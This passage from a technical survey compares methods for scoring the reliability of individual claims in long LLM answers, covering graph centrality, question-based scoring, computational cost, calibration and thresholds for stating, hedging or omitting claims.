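Plain counting is therefore degree centrality divided by $m$, and the two always rank claims in the same order.

The weakness of degree is that it produces many ties. With five answers it can take only six values, so a typical list of twenty or more claims has large blocks with the same score. Closeness centrality, the measure that Jiang and colleagues recommend, separates some of them. It measures how few steps along the links it takes to get from the claim to every other point. For a connected graph with $n_c$ claims, Bouchard and colleagues scale it so that the highest possible score is 1:

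$$C_C(a) = \frac{m + 2(n_c - 1)}{\sum_{v} d(a,v)},$$

where $d(a,v)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $a$ and $v$.

The chemist's four claims and the ten answers form a graph in which each claim is linked to the answers that support it. A claim is one step from those answers and three steps from the others, because a path runs through claim (a), which all ten answers support. Two claims are two steps apart if some answer supports both, and four if none does. If the one answer that supports (d), the prize claim, also supports (b) and (c), the distances from (d) add up to 1 + 9 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 34. The score is the smallest possible total, 16, divided by the actual total, so (d) scores 16/34 = 0.47. The scores for (a), (b) and (c) are 1.0, 0.80 and 0.53.

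If the answer that mentions the prize gives a different birthplace and a different year, (d) is four steps from (b) and (c), the distances add up to 38, and its score falls to 0.42. Its degree would be 1 in both cases. Closeness thus scores a claim higher when the answer it comes from agrees with the others. Jiang and colleagues found that, in GPT-3.5 biographies, false claims were on average farther from the other claims than true ones were, a difference that closeness reflects.

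Network analysis has many other centrality measures. In the table, $n$ is the number of points in the graph and $k_u$ is the number of links at point $u$.

| Measure | Formula for claim $a$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | $\frac{1}{H}\sum_{v}\frac{1}{d(a,v)}$, with $H$ the largest possible value | Nearness to other points, with distant points counting little |
| Betweenness | $\sum_{s,t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(a)}{\sigma_{st}}$, scaled to at most 1 | Share of the shortest paths between other points, $\sigma_{st}$, that run through the claim |
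| Eigenvector | $C_E(a)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_u A_{au}C_E(u)$, with $\lambda$ the largest eigenvalue of $A$ | Links to points that are themselves important |
| PageRank | $C_P(a)=\frac{1-q}{n}+q\sum_u A_{au}\frac{C_P(u)}{k_u}$, with $q$ usually 0.85 | How often a random walk that sometimes restarts elsewhere visits the claim |
| Laplacian | $\frac{E(G)-E(G_{-a})}{E(G)}$ | Loss in the graph's energy (the sum of squared eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix) when the claim is removed |

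Some centrality measures suit this task badly. Betweenness, for example, gives a score of 0 to every claim supported by only one answer, whatever that answer contains, because such a claim can't lie on a path between two other points in the graph.

None of the centralities solves the silence problem, because a missing link can mean either that an answer contradicts the claim or that it never addresses the matter, and the graph doesn't record which. In the example, the claim about the prize still ranks last.

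Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, use the same links but take the claims from a single low-temperature answer. An algorithm sorts the points into a tree of nested groups, choosing the tree that describes the graph most compactly. A claim's uncertainty adds up one term for each group $\alpha$ on the way from the root of the tree to the claim:

$$\text{SeSE}(a) = -\sum_{\alpha}\frac{g_\alpha}{\text{vol}(G)}\log_2\frac{V_\alpha}{V_{\alpha^-}}.$$

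Here $g_\alpha$ is the number of links that enter the group from outside, $V_\alpha$ is the number of link ends inside it, $V_{\alpha^-}$ is the same count for the next larger group, and $\text{vol}(G)$ is the count for the whole graph. SeSE aims to give low uncertainty to claims in densely linked regions, but the formula doesn't do this in the simplest case, where every point sits directly under the root. The chemist's graph has 44 link ends, so claim (a) gets $-\frac{10}{44}\log_2\frac{10}{44} = 0.49$ and claim (d) gets 0.12, the opposite of the intended order. The intended order would have to come from the deeper levels of the tree.

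### Asking about the claim directly

A question can force the model to address a matter that its long answers leave out. Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to paragraphs this way:

1. A model extracts the claims from the main answer.
2. For each claim, a model writes one or more questions that the claim would answer.
3. The original model answers each question several times, without the main answer in view.
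4. Software groups the answers by meaning and computes their entropy.

If $Q_a$ is the set of questions for claim $a$, its uncertainty is the average

$$U(a) = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q \in Q_a} SE(q),$$

where $SE(q)$ is the semantic entropy of the answers to $q$.

Suppose that ten answers to "In what year was she born?" give 1931 four times, 1933 four times and 1929 twice, so the entropy is 1.05. If nine of ten answers to "What did she win in 1968?" name the same minor prize, the entropy is 0.33. The prize looks more reliable than the year, although nine of the ten long answers left it out. If the model had made the prize up, its answers would probably name several different prizes, and the entropy would be high. Questioning can therefore distinguish a true claim that the model rarely includes from one that it made up, which the other scorers can't do.

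Bouchard and colleagues generalise the last step. For $k$ extra answers $z_1,\dots,z_k$ to a question and a first answer $z_0$, they compute

$$S_Q(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\eta(z_0,z_j),$$

with $\eta$ as any measure of agreement, such as exact match or $1-p_c$. This formula compares the short answers only with each other. If all of them gave 1929, the score would be perfect, even though the claim under review says 1931.

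#### Removing the surrounding text

Questioning also changes the text that the model is continuing. In a long answer, each token depends on everything before it. After the Byrne biography called him an architect, the model added a matching firm, landmark tower and two awards. Three of the five answers, counting the one under review, called him an architect, so that false claim got a support score of 0.6. Resampling can't reveal the error if most samples start with the same mistake.

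IUQ asks about each claim in a separate session. When the researchers asked "What is Rory Byrne's profession?" three times, the model once answered architect and twice civil engineer. None of these matched the encyclopedia, but the disagreement showed that the model wasn't sure. IUQ turns such disagreement into a faithfulness score. For the $i$-th claim $c_i$, with questions $Q_i$,

$$F(c_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q \in Q_i} X(A_q, C_{\le i}).$$

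$X$ is a model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far the answers $A_q$ contradict the claims up to and including $c_i$. For Byrne's profession, the estimates for the three answers were 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.83, so $F = 1 - 0.83 = 0.17$. The model gave 0.5 to the answer "He is an architect" when comparing it with the claim that he is an Irish architect, which shows how noisy a model's judgment of equivalence can be.

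IUQ then passes the damage on to later claims, since they may rest on the same false start:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1-F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}.$$

The exponential makes an unfaithful claim affect the claims just after it the most. The final uncertainty is printed as $U(c_i) = S(c_i)\cdot W(c_i)$, which would make a claim more uncertain the more answers support it. The discussion of the Byrne case treats low faithfulness as a reason to give support less weight, so the formula as printed is probably not what the researchers intended.

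Fan and colleagues tested whether the earlier text matters by comparing the answers with the claims after $c_i$ instead of those before it. The original version ranked claims better than this reversed version in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the reversed version still beat plain counting in 11 of the 12, so much of the benefit may come from asking questions at all.

#### Claims with several good questions

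Questioning is weakest at the step that turns a claim into a question, as in the example of Katherine Ryan's professions. Claim (d) could lead to "What did she win in 1968?", "In what year did she win a minor prize?" or "Who won a minor prize in 1968?", and each can give a different score. If she also won a minor prize in 1952, the second question has two correct answers. A model that knows both might give each half the time, and the entropy would then be 0.69, about twice that of the first question. The third question has a great many correct answers.

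Averaging over questions reduces the effect of a bad one but doesn't remove it. IUQ allows up to three questions per claim. Bouchard and colleagues used one per claim and two per sentence. Their prompt requires questions with a short, well-defined answer, and forbids yes-or-no questions and specific facts from the claim. Without the ban on facts, a question such as "In what year did she win a minor prize?" would presuppose the prize, and a model could supply a year for a prize that never existed.

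Checking for contradiction instead of spread causes the opposite error. When the researchers asked what award Byrne had received, the model's answers were architecture medals that didn't match the invented award in the biography. Since a person can receive several awards, the judge detected little contradiction, and the false claim got a faithfulness score of 0.72. Its support score of 0.2 was a better indication that it was false.

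Scoring larger units of text may help. Farquhar and colleagues split paragraphs into pieces that each hold several atomic claims, and Bouchard and colleagues suggest this as one reason the method did better in the original tests than in their own.

### What each method costs

The computation goes into generating text (samples, claim lists, questions and short answers) and checking agreement between pairs of texts. A small NLI model can do the checks with little computation, but if a language model does them, each check requires another call.

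Counting needs $m$ calls to sample the answers, one to split the main answer into claims, and $N$ checks against each sample. Grouping also has to split the samples, which adds $m$ calls. It can then compare claims using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, without further model calls. If a model judged every pair instead, ten samples and a main answer with 25 claims each would give 275 claims and 37,675 pairs to judge.

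The graph method adds about $m$ merging calls and then checks every distinct claim against every sample. Bouchard and colleagues found about three times as many distinct claims across the samples as in the main answer, so this takes about $3mN$ checks. The questioning method doesn't need long samples. For each claim, one call writes $Q$ questions, and the model answers each question $k+1$ times. The last column of the table uses $m = 10$, $N = 25$, $Q = 1$ and $k = 5$.

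| Method | Generation calls | Agreement checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | $m + 1$ | $mN$ | 11 calls, 250 checks |
| Grouping, with embeddings | $2m + 1$ | none by a model | 21 calls |
| Graph | $3m + 1$ | about $3mN$ | 31 calls, 750 checks |
| Questioning | $1 + N(1 + Q(k+1))$ | $kQN$ | 176 calls, 125 checks |

On each dataset, an NLI model running on one modest graphics card took about 2.5 hours to do the checks for counting and about 7.5 hours to do those for the graph. Scoring sentences instead of claims took half an hour. Smaller samples also save money, and Bouchard and colleagues found that sampling more than five answers usually improved AUROC by less than 0.01.

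If a language model does the checks, they use most of the tokens, because the model has to read a whole sampled answer again for each one. In experiments with five samples, Fan and colleagues report averages per prompt of 1,331 tokens for sampling, 2,906 for claim extraction and 135,597 for the support checks. The checks thus account for about 97% of the tokens used in plain counting.

IUQ does all of this and adds questions, answers and contradiction estimates, which take another 113,867 tokens. Fan and colleagues put the increase over the graph method at about 47%, but their baseline includes 99,586 tokens for grading the claims against Wikipedia, which a deployed system wouldn't need. Without the grading, IUQ uses about 81% more tokens than the graph method.

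## How well agreement between samples predicts truth

Graph and questioning methods need several times as much computation as counting, so they are worthwhile only if they catch more false claims. Bouchard and colleagues ran all of these methods on the same answers. Counting did about as well as the graph methods and much better than questioning, but even in its best results it ranked a false claim above a true one about one time in five.

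### The scorers compared on the same answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote 500 biographies from the Bios prompts and 400 answers about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The team resampled ten answers per prompt for counting and the graph methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each claim true if the Wikipedia article on the subject supported it. The team left out subjective claims because an article can't settle them.

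The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best variant of each kind of scorer for each model:

| Scorer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Counting supporting answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| The model's stated confidence in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Questions about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
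| Best scorer for whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Counting with the entailment probability $p_e$ came within 0.01 of the best claim scorer in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The graph methods led in most combinations, but by tiny margins. Choosing the best of five centrality measures after seeing the results also slightly inflates their scores. Because the graph methods need about three times as many checks, Bouchard and colleagues recommend counting as the default.

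The results also help settle how to treat sampled answers that don't mention a claim. Counting them as agreement, which means scoring the claim by the probability that a sample doesn't contradict it, lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.09 compared with $p_e$. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested excluding them on three small models and three datasets, which lowered AUROC by 0.17 to 0.19 every time. On average, then, a detail that other answers don't mention is more likely to be false.

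Sentences were harder to judge than claims. For each model and dataset, the best sentence scorer trailed the best claim scorer by 0.05 to 0.12. One wrong detail makes a whole sentence false, even if the samples support everything else in it. Noisier sentence labels may also explain part of the gap. When GPT-4o regraded a subset of the claims and sentences, it agreed with Gemini's verdict on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences.

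Mistakes in extracting claims probably explain few of the claim-level errors. Two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the answer and 13 that needed more context. They also found three claims that the extractor had missed.

#### Why biographies gave better results

The biographies cover both famous and obscure people, while the science and geography set contains the 100 topics with the longest Wikipedia articles in each category. A model's answers tend to agree and be true for famous people, but disagree and be false for obscure ones. Agreement can therefore get a good AUROC on pooled biographies by separating famous people from obscure ones, even if it ranks the claims within each biography poorly.

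Whole-answer scores fit this explanation. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the counting scores in each answer and found that the average correlated with the answer's share of true claims at 0.56 to 0.73 for biographies, but only 0.09 to 0.50 for the science and geography answers. A system that deletes claims from one biography needs to rank the claims within it, which a pooled AUROC doesn't measure directly.

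### Adapting methods made for short answers

Most uncertainty methods were developed for short answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) tested whether 19 of them, including semantic entropy, similarity between samples, token probabilities and stated confidence, could score claims in long text. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini answered 50 questions from Bios and 50 from LongFact, and the SAFE checker supplied the truth labels.

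Each method expects a question and a short answer, so the team tried three ways of supplying them:

1. Use the original prompt as the question and the claim as the answer.
2. Have a model write a question that the claim would answer, and use the claim as the answer.
3. Write the same kind of question, have the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If the new answer doesn't match the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

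The third way generally worked best and the first worst. With methods like semantic entropy, which score only the question, the first way gives every claim in an answer the same score. The third also catches cases where the short answers agree with each other but not with the claim. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores almost always helped.

The adapted methods did worse on long answers than on short ones. On short answers, the best single method had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.78 for Llama and 0.77 for GPT-4o mini. This ratio measures how well a method discards wrong answers first, and is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect order. The methods also did worse on LongFact than on biographies, as in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues.

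Questioning did well in Bakman and colleagues' test and poorly in Bouchard and colleagues', but these results don't contradict each other. Bakman and colleagues compared questioning with weaker ways of adapting the same methods and didn't include counting. Bouchard and colleagues wrote only one question per claim and didn't check the new answers against the claim, so their test may understate how well questioning can work.

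### Agreement and the model's own confidence

Instead of sampling long answers, a system can ask the model how sure it is of each claim. *Atomic Calibration* compared the two approaches on seven open models, with 20 resampled answers per prompt. GPT-4o checked the claims against Wikipedia and Google Search. The table gives the AUROC of counting, followed by that of the model's own rating from 0 to 10:

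| Model | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.67 | 0.82 / 0.80 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.84 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.63 | 0.83 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.78 / 0.79 |

For the small models, counting how many samples agreed with a claim predicted its truth clearly better than the models' own ratings did. The large models rated their own claims more accurately, and on LongFact and WildHallu their ratings matched or slightly beat agreement. On those two sets, agreement also ranked claims less well for the large models than for the small ones, possibly because a larger model's remaining errors are more often ones it repeats across samples.

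#### What combining them gains

Counting and self-rating correlate only weakly at the level of claims, so each may catch errors that the other misses. The simplest combination is a weighted average of the agreement score $A$ and the self-rating $B$, with the weight $\alpha$ tuned on labelled claims:

$$C = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)B.$$

*Atomic Calibration* proposes shifting the weight by $\gamma(B-A)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.1. Substituting the new weight into the average gives

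$$C' = C - \gamma(A-B)^2,$$

so the method lowers confidence whenever the two scores disagree, whichever is higher. If agreement is 0.9 and the self-rating is 0.3, an equal weighting gives 0.6, and the penalty lowers it to 0.564.

For Llama 3 8B, this raised AUROC over counting alone from 0.83 to 0.85 on biographies, from 0.77 to 0.80 on LongFact and from 0.82 to 0.88 on WildHallu. It also cut the calibration error by more than half on each dataset. With Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, which used a different self-evaluation, the same method gained only 0.01 to 0.03 in AUROC. The plain weighted average ranked claims at least as well as the adjusted one in five of the nine tests, so most of the ranking gain comes from using both signals. The penalty mainly improved calibration on biographies and WildHallu. Combining two kinds of self-evaluation helped little.

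#### A test in which stated confidence did better

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, stated confidence did worse than counting agreement in all ten combinations, by 0.04 to 0.17. Their prompt allowed only six phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain", which produces many ties. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on short answers in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*.

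One experiment tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. Each model answered each question once with a numerical confidence, then three more times. The agreement score was the share of those three answers that matched the first. The researchers read every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong, corrected seven of these verdicts and dropped one disputed question.

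| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| AUROC of agreement among three samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| AUROC of the average of the two | 0.973 | 0.926 |
| Wrong answers out of 99 | 9 | 8 |
| Wrong answers that all three samples repeated | 4 | 2 |

The gap is large, but it is based on 17 wrong answers in total. With nine errors, changing one error's score can move the AUROC by up to 0.11. Three samples allow only four scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1), so most answers tie, whereas the long-form tests used 10 or 20 samples. Short answers also avoid the problem of samples that don't mention a claim, since every sample has to address the question. The result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence would beat agreement on claims in a biography.

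Stated confidence has its own weakness, because it depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the probability of being right in two other ways, the new wording alone moved that probability across a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

A separate test on biographies measured only stated confidence. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and gave a confidence for each claim. Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers read those 20 and overturned 15 of the verdicts. In the final count, Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five and left 12 unsettled.

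The average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, and one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. The AUROC was 0.884, but five false claims are too few to make this figure reliable. A model limited to five claims about a person can also choose the safest ones, while full biographies contain more obscure details and more errors.

### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

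Agreement fails mainly when a model has firmly learned a falsehood, because sampling again usually changes only the wording. In six cases, all three samples repeated the same wrong answer, including one about a boxer and another about the origin of the ambulance.

The failure also limits how good the ranking can be. An error that all samples repeat has the highest possible score, so a true answer can at best tie with it, and a tie counts as half in the AUROC. For DeepSeek Flash, four of the nine errors had the top score. Even if every true answer also had the top score, the AUROC could not exceed

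$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5}{9} = 0.78.$$

The measured value was 0.765, so repeated errors account for nearly all of the shortfall. For Sonnet, the limit is 0.875 and the measured value was 0.790. True answers that the samples didn't all repeat also lowered Sonnet's result.

More samples would help with some of these errors. Suppose that a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time. Three samples will all repeat it in about half of cases ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), but ten samples will do so in only 11%. In general, let $p(a)$ be the probability that a new answer supports claim $a$. With $m$ independent samples, the agreement score has

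$$\text{mean } p(a) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{\frac{p(a)(1-p(a))}{m}}.$$

Larger samples reduce random error, but the score approaches $p(a)$, the probability that the model gives answer $a$, which may have little to do with whether $a$ is true. If 95% of the model's answers give 1931 as the chemist's birth year, a thousand samples will give that false year a score of about 0.95. This fits the results of Bouchard and colleagues, in which going from one sample to three raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 but going beyond five added almost nothing.

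Detecting a falsehood that the model has firmly learned requires information beyond the samples. The model's own rating of the claim may help, although the same bad training data can distort it. Checking the claim against documents is more independent. Repeated falsehoods also matter in training, because a model can learn to give more consistent answers without becoming more accurate (see the section on training models to omit weakly supported claims).

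### True details that few samples mention

Treating a sample's omission of a claim as evidence against it works well on average, but it penalises true details that the model seldom includes, such as a chemist's minor prize. Such details are common. Bouchard and colleagues found 2.2 to 3.2 times as many distinct claims across the samples as in the main answer. If the samples are about as long as the main answer, the average distinct claim appears in only 3 to 4.5 of ten answers.

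*Atomic Calibration* divided the claims of each answer into five equal parts, from beginning to end, and found that the average agreement score was lowest in the middle. The model's own confidence instead fell steadily towards the end. The researchers suggest that agreement is lowest in the middle because answers open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which most samples share. The middle covers careers and achievements, and each sample picks different ones. If they are right, agreement there is low partly because the samples choose different facts, whether or not those facts are true.

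The usual labels hide much of this failure. Under the FActScore rules that Bouchard and colleagues used, a claim counts as false if it isn't in the Wikipedia article. A real but minor prize that is missing from both the samples and the article would get a low score and a "false" label, which the test would count as a success. The measured AUROC therefore probably overstates how well agreement works on the details it handles worst.

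Obscure subjects should make the problem worse, since Wikipedia can confirm fewer claims about them and the model repeats fewer facts reliably. These studies don't report how AUROC changes with a subject's fame, so the evidence is indirect. WildHallu offers the closest test, because about half of its subjects have no Wikipedia page and *Atomic Calibration* could also check claims through Google Search. Counting scored 0.78 to 0.83 there, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 on biographies, so agreement still predicts truth on less documented subjects. But these figures pool claims across subjects, so they can stay high if the model's claims about obscure subjects are mostly false and mostly inconsistent, even if the few true claims about an obscure person score no higher than the false ones.

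### Ranking claims and estimating probabilities

PageRank, one of the graph measures, was among the better measures at ranking true claims above false ones in the science and geography tests, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72, but its calibration error was 0.67 to 0.73. The error is this large because the scores of all the points in a graph add up to 1. With 75 distinct claims and ten answers, the average score is about 0.01, so if 72% of claims are true, reading the scores as probabilities gives an error of about 0.71.

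This calibration error is easy to correct with a set of checked claims, by replacing each score with the share of claims near that score that turned out to be true. The ranking doesn't change as long as higher scores still map to higher probabilities. Counting also needs correction, though less, since its calibration error was 0.10 to 0.17 across the ten combinations. Rescaling can't fix poor ranking, because it can't separate true and false claims that have the same score.

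Which property matters depends on what a system does with the scores:

| Use | What the scores must provide |
|---|---|
| Delete the weakest fifth of the claims in each answer | A good ranking within each answer |
| Prefer the better supported of two claims or answers in training | A good ranking |
| Delete every claim below one fixed threshold | A good ranking, and scores that mean the same on every topic |
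| Print "about 70% likely", or choose between "probably" and "almost certainly" | Good calibration, and enough ranking ability to tell claims apart |

The last row needs both because a system could score every claim in a dataset 0.7. If 70% of the claims are true, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help in choosing which claims to doubt.

Fixed thresholds often fail when the topic changes. Bakman and colleagues tested this on short answers. They chose each threshold to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then measured how far the share it actually caught was from the target. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a threshold on the similarity between samples missed the target by an average of 4 percentage points when tuned on other TriviaQA questions and 17 points when tuned on school mathematics problems. Thresholds on semantic entropy missed by 4 and 7 points, and thresholds on stated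 confidence missed by 17 and 28.

Bouchard and colleagues report that thresholds transfer well between their two datasets, but their evidence is weak. They tuned thresholds for Llama 4 to maximise F1. On biographies, a counting threshold tuned on biographies scored 0.840, and one tuned on the science and geography answers scored 0.812. Of the biography claims, 68.6% were true, so if F1 counts true claims as positives, as the reported values suggest, accepting every claim would score $2 \times 0.686/1.686 = 0.81$. By this measure, the transferred threshold was no better than no filter. On the science and geography answers, even the threshold tuned on those answers scored 0.844, about the same as accepting everything.

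## Factual precision against informativeness: when to state, hedge or omit

Deleting every doubtful claim makes an answer more accurate but less useful. How many a system should delete depends on how much a reader gains from a true claim and loses from a false one. A developer who puts numbers on that gain and loss can use simple algebra to find the probability below which the system should leave a claim out.

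### The threshold for stating a claim

Suppose that a true claim is worth 1, a false claim costs $k$, and an omitted claim is worth 0. If $p$ is the probability that the claim is true, the expected value of stating it is

$$p - k(1-p),$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 0.75, and at nine times it is 0.9. An answer about drug doses needs a much larger $k$ than a film synopsis.

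The threshold is the lowest probability a claim can have and still be stated, so the stated claims will on average be more accurate than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the chemist's biography keeps the claims that score 1.0 and 0.8, and its expected precision is 0.9. A developer who wants 90% of stated claims to be true therefore doesn't have to omit every claim that scores below 0.9.

A fixed cost for every claim, true or false, has the same effect. If each stated claim costs $\lambda$ and a true one earns 1, the expected value is $p - \lambda$, and stating pays when $p > \lambda$. Since

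$$p - k(1-p) = (1+k)\left(p - \frac{k}{1+k}\right),$$

setting $\lambda = k/(1+k)$ leads to exactly the same decisions. Charging 0.5 for each claim is equivalent to charging 1 for each false claim. CURE, a method in the section on training on claims checked against outside sources, uses a cost per claim.

*Only Say What You Know* derives this threshold for the steps of a model's reasoning and bounds the loss from inaccurate scores. If every score is within $\epsilon$ of the true probability, the rule loses at most $(1+k)\epsilon$ per claim compared with perfect scores, which is 0.2 when $k = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. An error changes the decision only if the score and the probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. The probability is then within $\epsilon$ of the threshold, where stating and omitting are worth nearly the same. The guarantee is weak for agreement scores, because $\epsilon$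 is large for a falsehood that every sample repeats.

### Hedging as a third choice

A system can also hedge a claim, as in "possibly in 1931". The following payoffs are one reasonable choice:

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| State | +1 | −1 |
| Hedge | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Omit | 0 | 0 |

Stating is then worth $2p - 1$ on average and hedging is worth $0.7p - 0.2$. Hedging beats omission when $p > 0.2/0.7$, about 0.29, and stating beats hedging when $p > 0.8/1.3$, about 0.62. The system omits claims with $p$ below about 0.29, hedges those between about 0.29 and 0.62, and states the rest.

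Not every set of payoffs leaves room for hedging. Let a hedged claim earn $h$ if true and cost $g$ if false. Hedging beats omission when $p > g/(h+g)$, and stating beats hedging when

$$p > \frac{k-g}{(k-g)+(1-h)}.$$

The first threshold is below the second only if $g < hk$. A hedge must therefore cut the penalty for a false claim by a larger proportion than it cuts the value of a true one. Here it halves the value and cuts the penalty by 80%. If it halved both, hedging would always be worth half as much as stating, so the system would never have a reason to hedge.

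Applied to the chemist, with the agreement scores used as probabilities, the rule gives:

| Claim | Score | Value if stated | Value if hedged | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) She was a chemist (true) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | State |
| (b) Born in Gothenburg (true) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | State |
| (c) Born in 1931 (false) | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.01 | Hedge |
| (d) Won a minor prize in 1968 (true) | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.13 | Omit |

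The new biography reads, "She was a chemist. She was born in Gothenburg, possibly in 1931." The precision of the stated claims rises from 75% to 100%, but the true claim about the prize is gone. The edit slightly lowers the total payoff, from 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.8, because hedging the year adds 0.8 and omitting the prize subtracts 1.

The choice for the year was also nearly a tie. Three of the ten samples gave 1931, and if only two had, the rule would have omitted the year. With ten samples, a score near 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance often decides whether such a claim falls above or below a threshold.

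### Calibrated scores and independent claims

Under the rule, a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the claim is true, which holds only if the scores are calibrated. Agreement scores are not well calibrated, so a system should first convert them to probabilities using claims already checked for accuracy.

That conversion is only as accurate as the checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproduction study, had two of its authors label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two gave the same label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates hold at every score, a claim with a 50% chance of passing the checker has a 66% chance of being true (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.35). A developer who wants to state every claim that is more likely true than false would then have to set the threshold at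 about 0.24 on a scale calibrated to this checker. A threshold of 0.5 would omit many true claims.

The rule also assumes that the value of one claim doesn't depend on which others are in the answer. This fails when one claim relies on another. For example, "The prize was for work on dyes" is useless if the system has removed the claim that mentions the prize. It also fails when claims overlap, because the value of the same fact is then counted several times.

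Claims can also be true or false together, for instance if the model has confused the chemist with another woman. Errors then come in clusters, but the thresholds don't change, because the expected total is still the sum of the separate expected values. The dependence matters more if a single error spoils the whole answer. Even if twenty claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, there is only a 36% chance that all are true, yet under the rule the model would state all of them even with $k = 10$.

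### Counting true claims, and F1@K

Most papers report precision next to a measure of informativeness instead of choosing a $k$. The simplest measure is the number of true claims, which falls from 3 to 2 for the chemist after editing.

F1@K, which comes from the SAFE checker, combines the two. For an answer with $|C|$ claims, of which $S$ are supported,

$$P = \frac{S}{|C|}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

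and the score is 0 if $S = 0$. $K$ is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* takes the median number of supported claims instead, which is usually lower. With either definition, adding a wordier model to the comparison can change every other model's score.

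The choice of $K$ can also change which text scores higher. If $K = 4$, the chemist's original biography scores 0.75 and the edited one, counting only its two stated claims, scores 0.67. If $K = 2$, the original scores 0.86 and the edited one scores 1.

F1@K has a decision threshold of its own. As long as $S$ is no larger than $K$, the formula simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{|C|+K},$$

and adding a claim raises the expected score when its probability is more than half the current score. For an answer that scores 0.7, any claim above 0.35 is worth adding, which corresponds to $k = 0.54$. F1@K is therefore quite tolerant of false claims in short answers. Once the answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise any further, and a new claim helps only if its probability is above roughly the answer's current precision.

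Capping recall at $K$ supported claims can hide a loss of content. In *Only Say What You Know*, a training method shortened Qwen3 14B's answers by 61%, while average recall fell only from 79.9 to 78.8. Some of the removed text was probably false or uncheckable, but an answer with $2K$ supported claims could also lose half of them without lowering its recall.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls $K$ a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims directly. It objects that $K$ doesn't reflect how many facts a good answer could contain, and that recall can exceed 1. Only the first objection applies to the capped formula above. But true, irrelevant claims raise the count, so the paper measures helpfulness separately.

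Scoring also needs a rule for refusals, since precision is undefined for an answer without claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that VeriScore gives such answers a precision of zero. On a set of fact-seeking instructions, FAITH, one of the methods it tested, had a precision of 0.101 with the empty answers included and 0.781 without them. In *Only Say What You Know*, training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse whole questions lowered its precision from 62.9 to 26.7 and its recall from 67.7 to 25.4. Much of the fall in precision probably comes from refusals being scored as zero and not from false claims, but the fall in recall is a real loss to the reader.

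### Recall against a list of facts

A single $K$ sets the same target for a question that needs two facts as for one that needs fifty. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead measures recall against a separate list of facts for each prompt. Its test set, FactRBench, has 1,096 prompts. For the 649 from FactBench, the list contains claims from four large models' answers that a checker found supported. For the other 447, questions from moderated Reddit forums, the list comes from popular human answers. The team removed prompts such as a request for the ten best restaurants in Tokyo, because no list could be complete.

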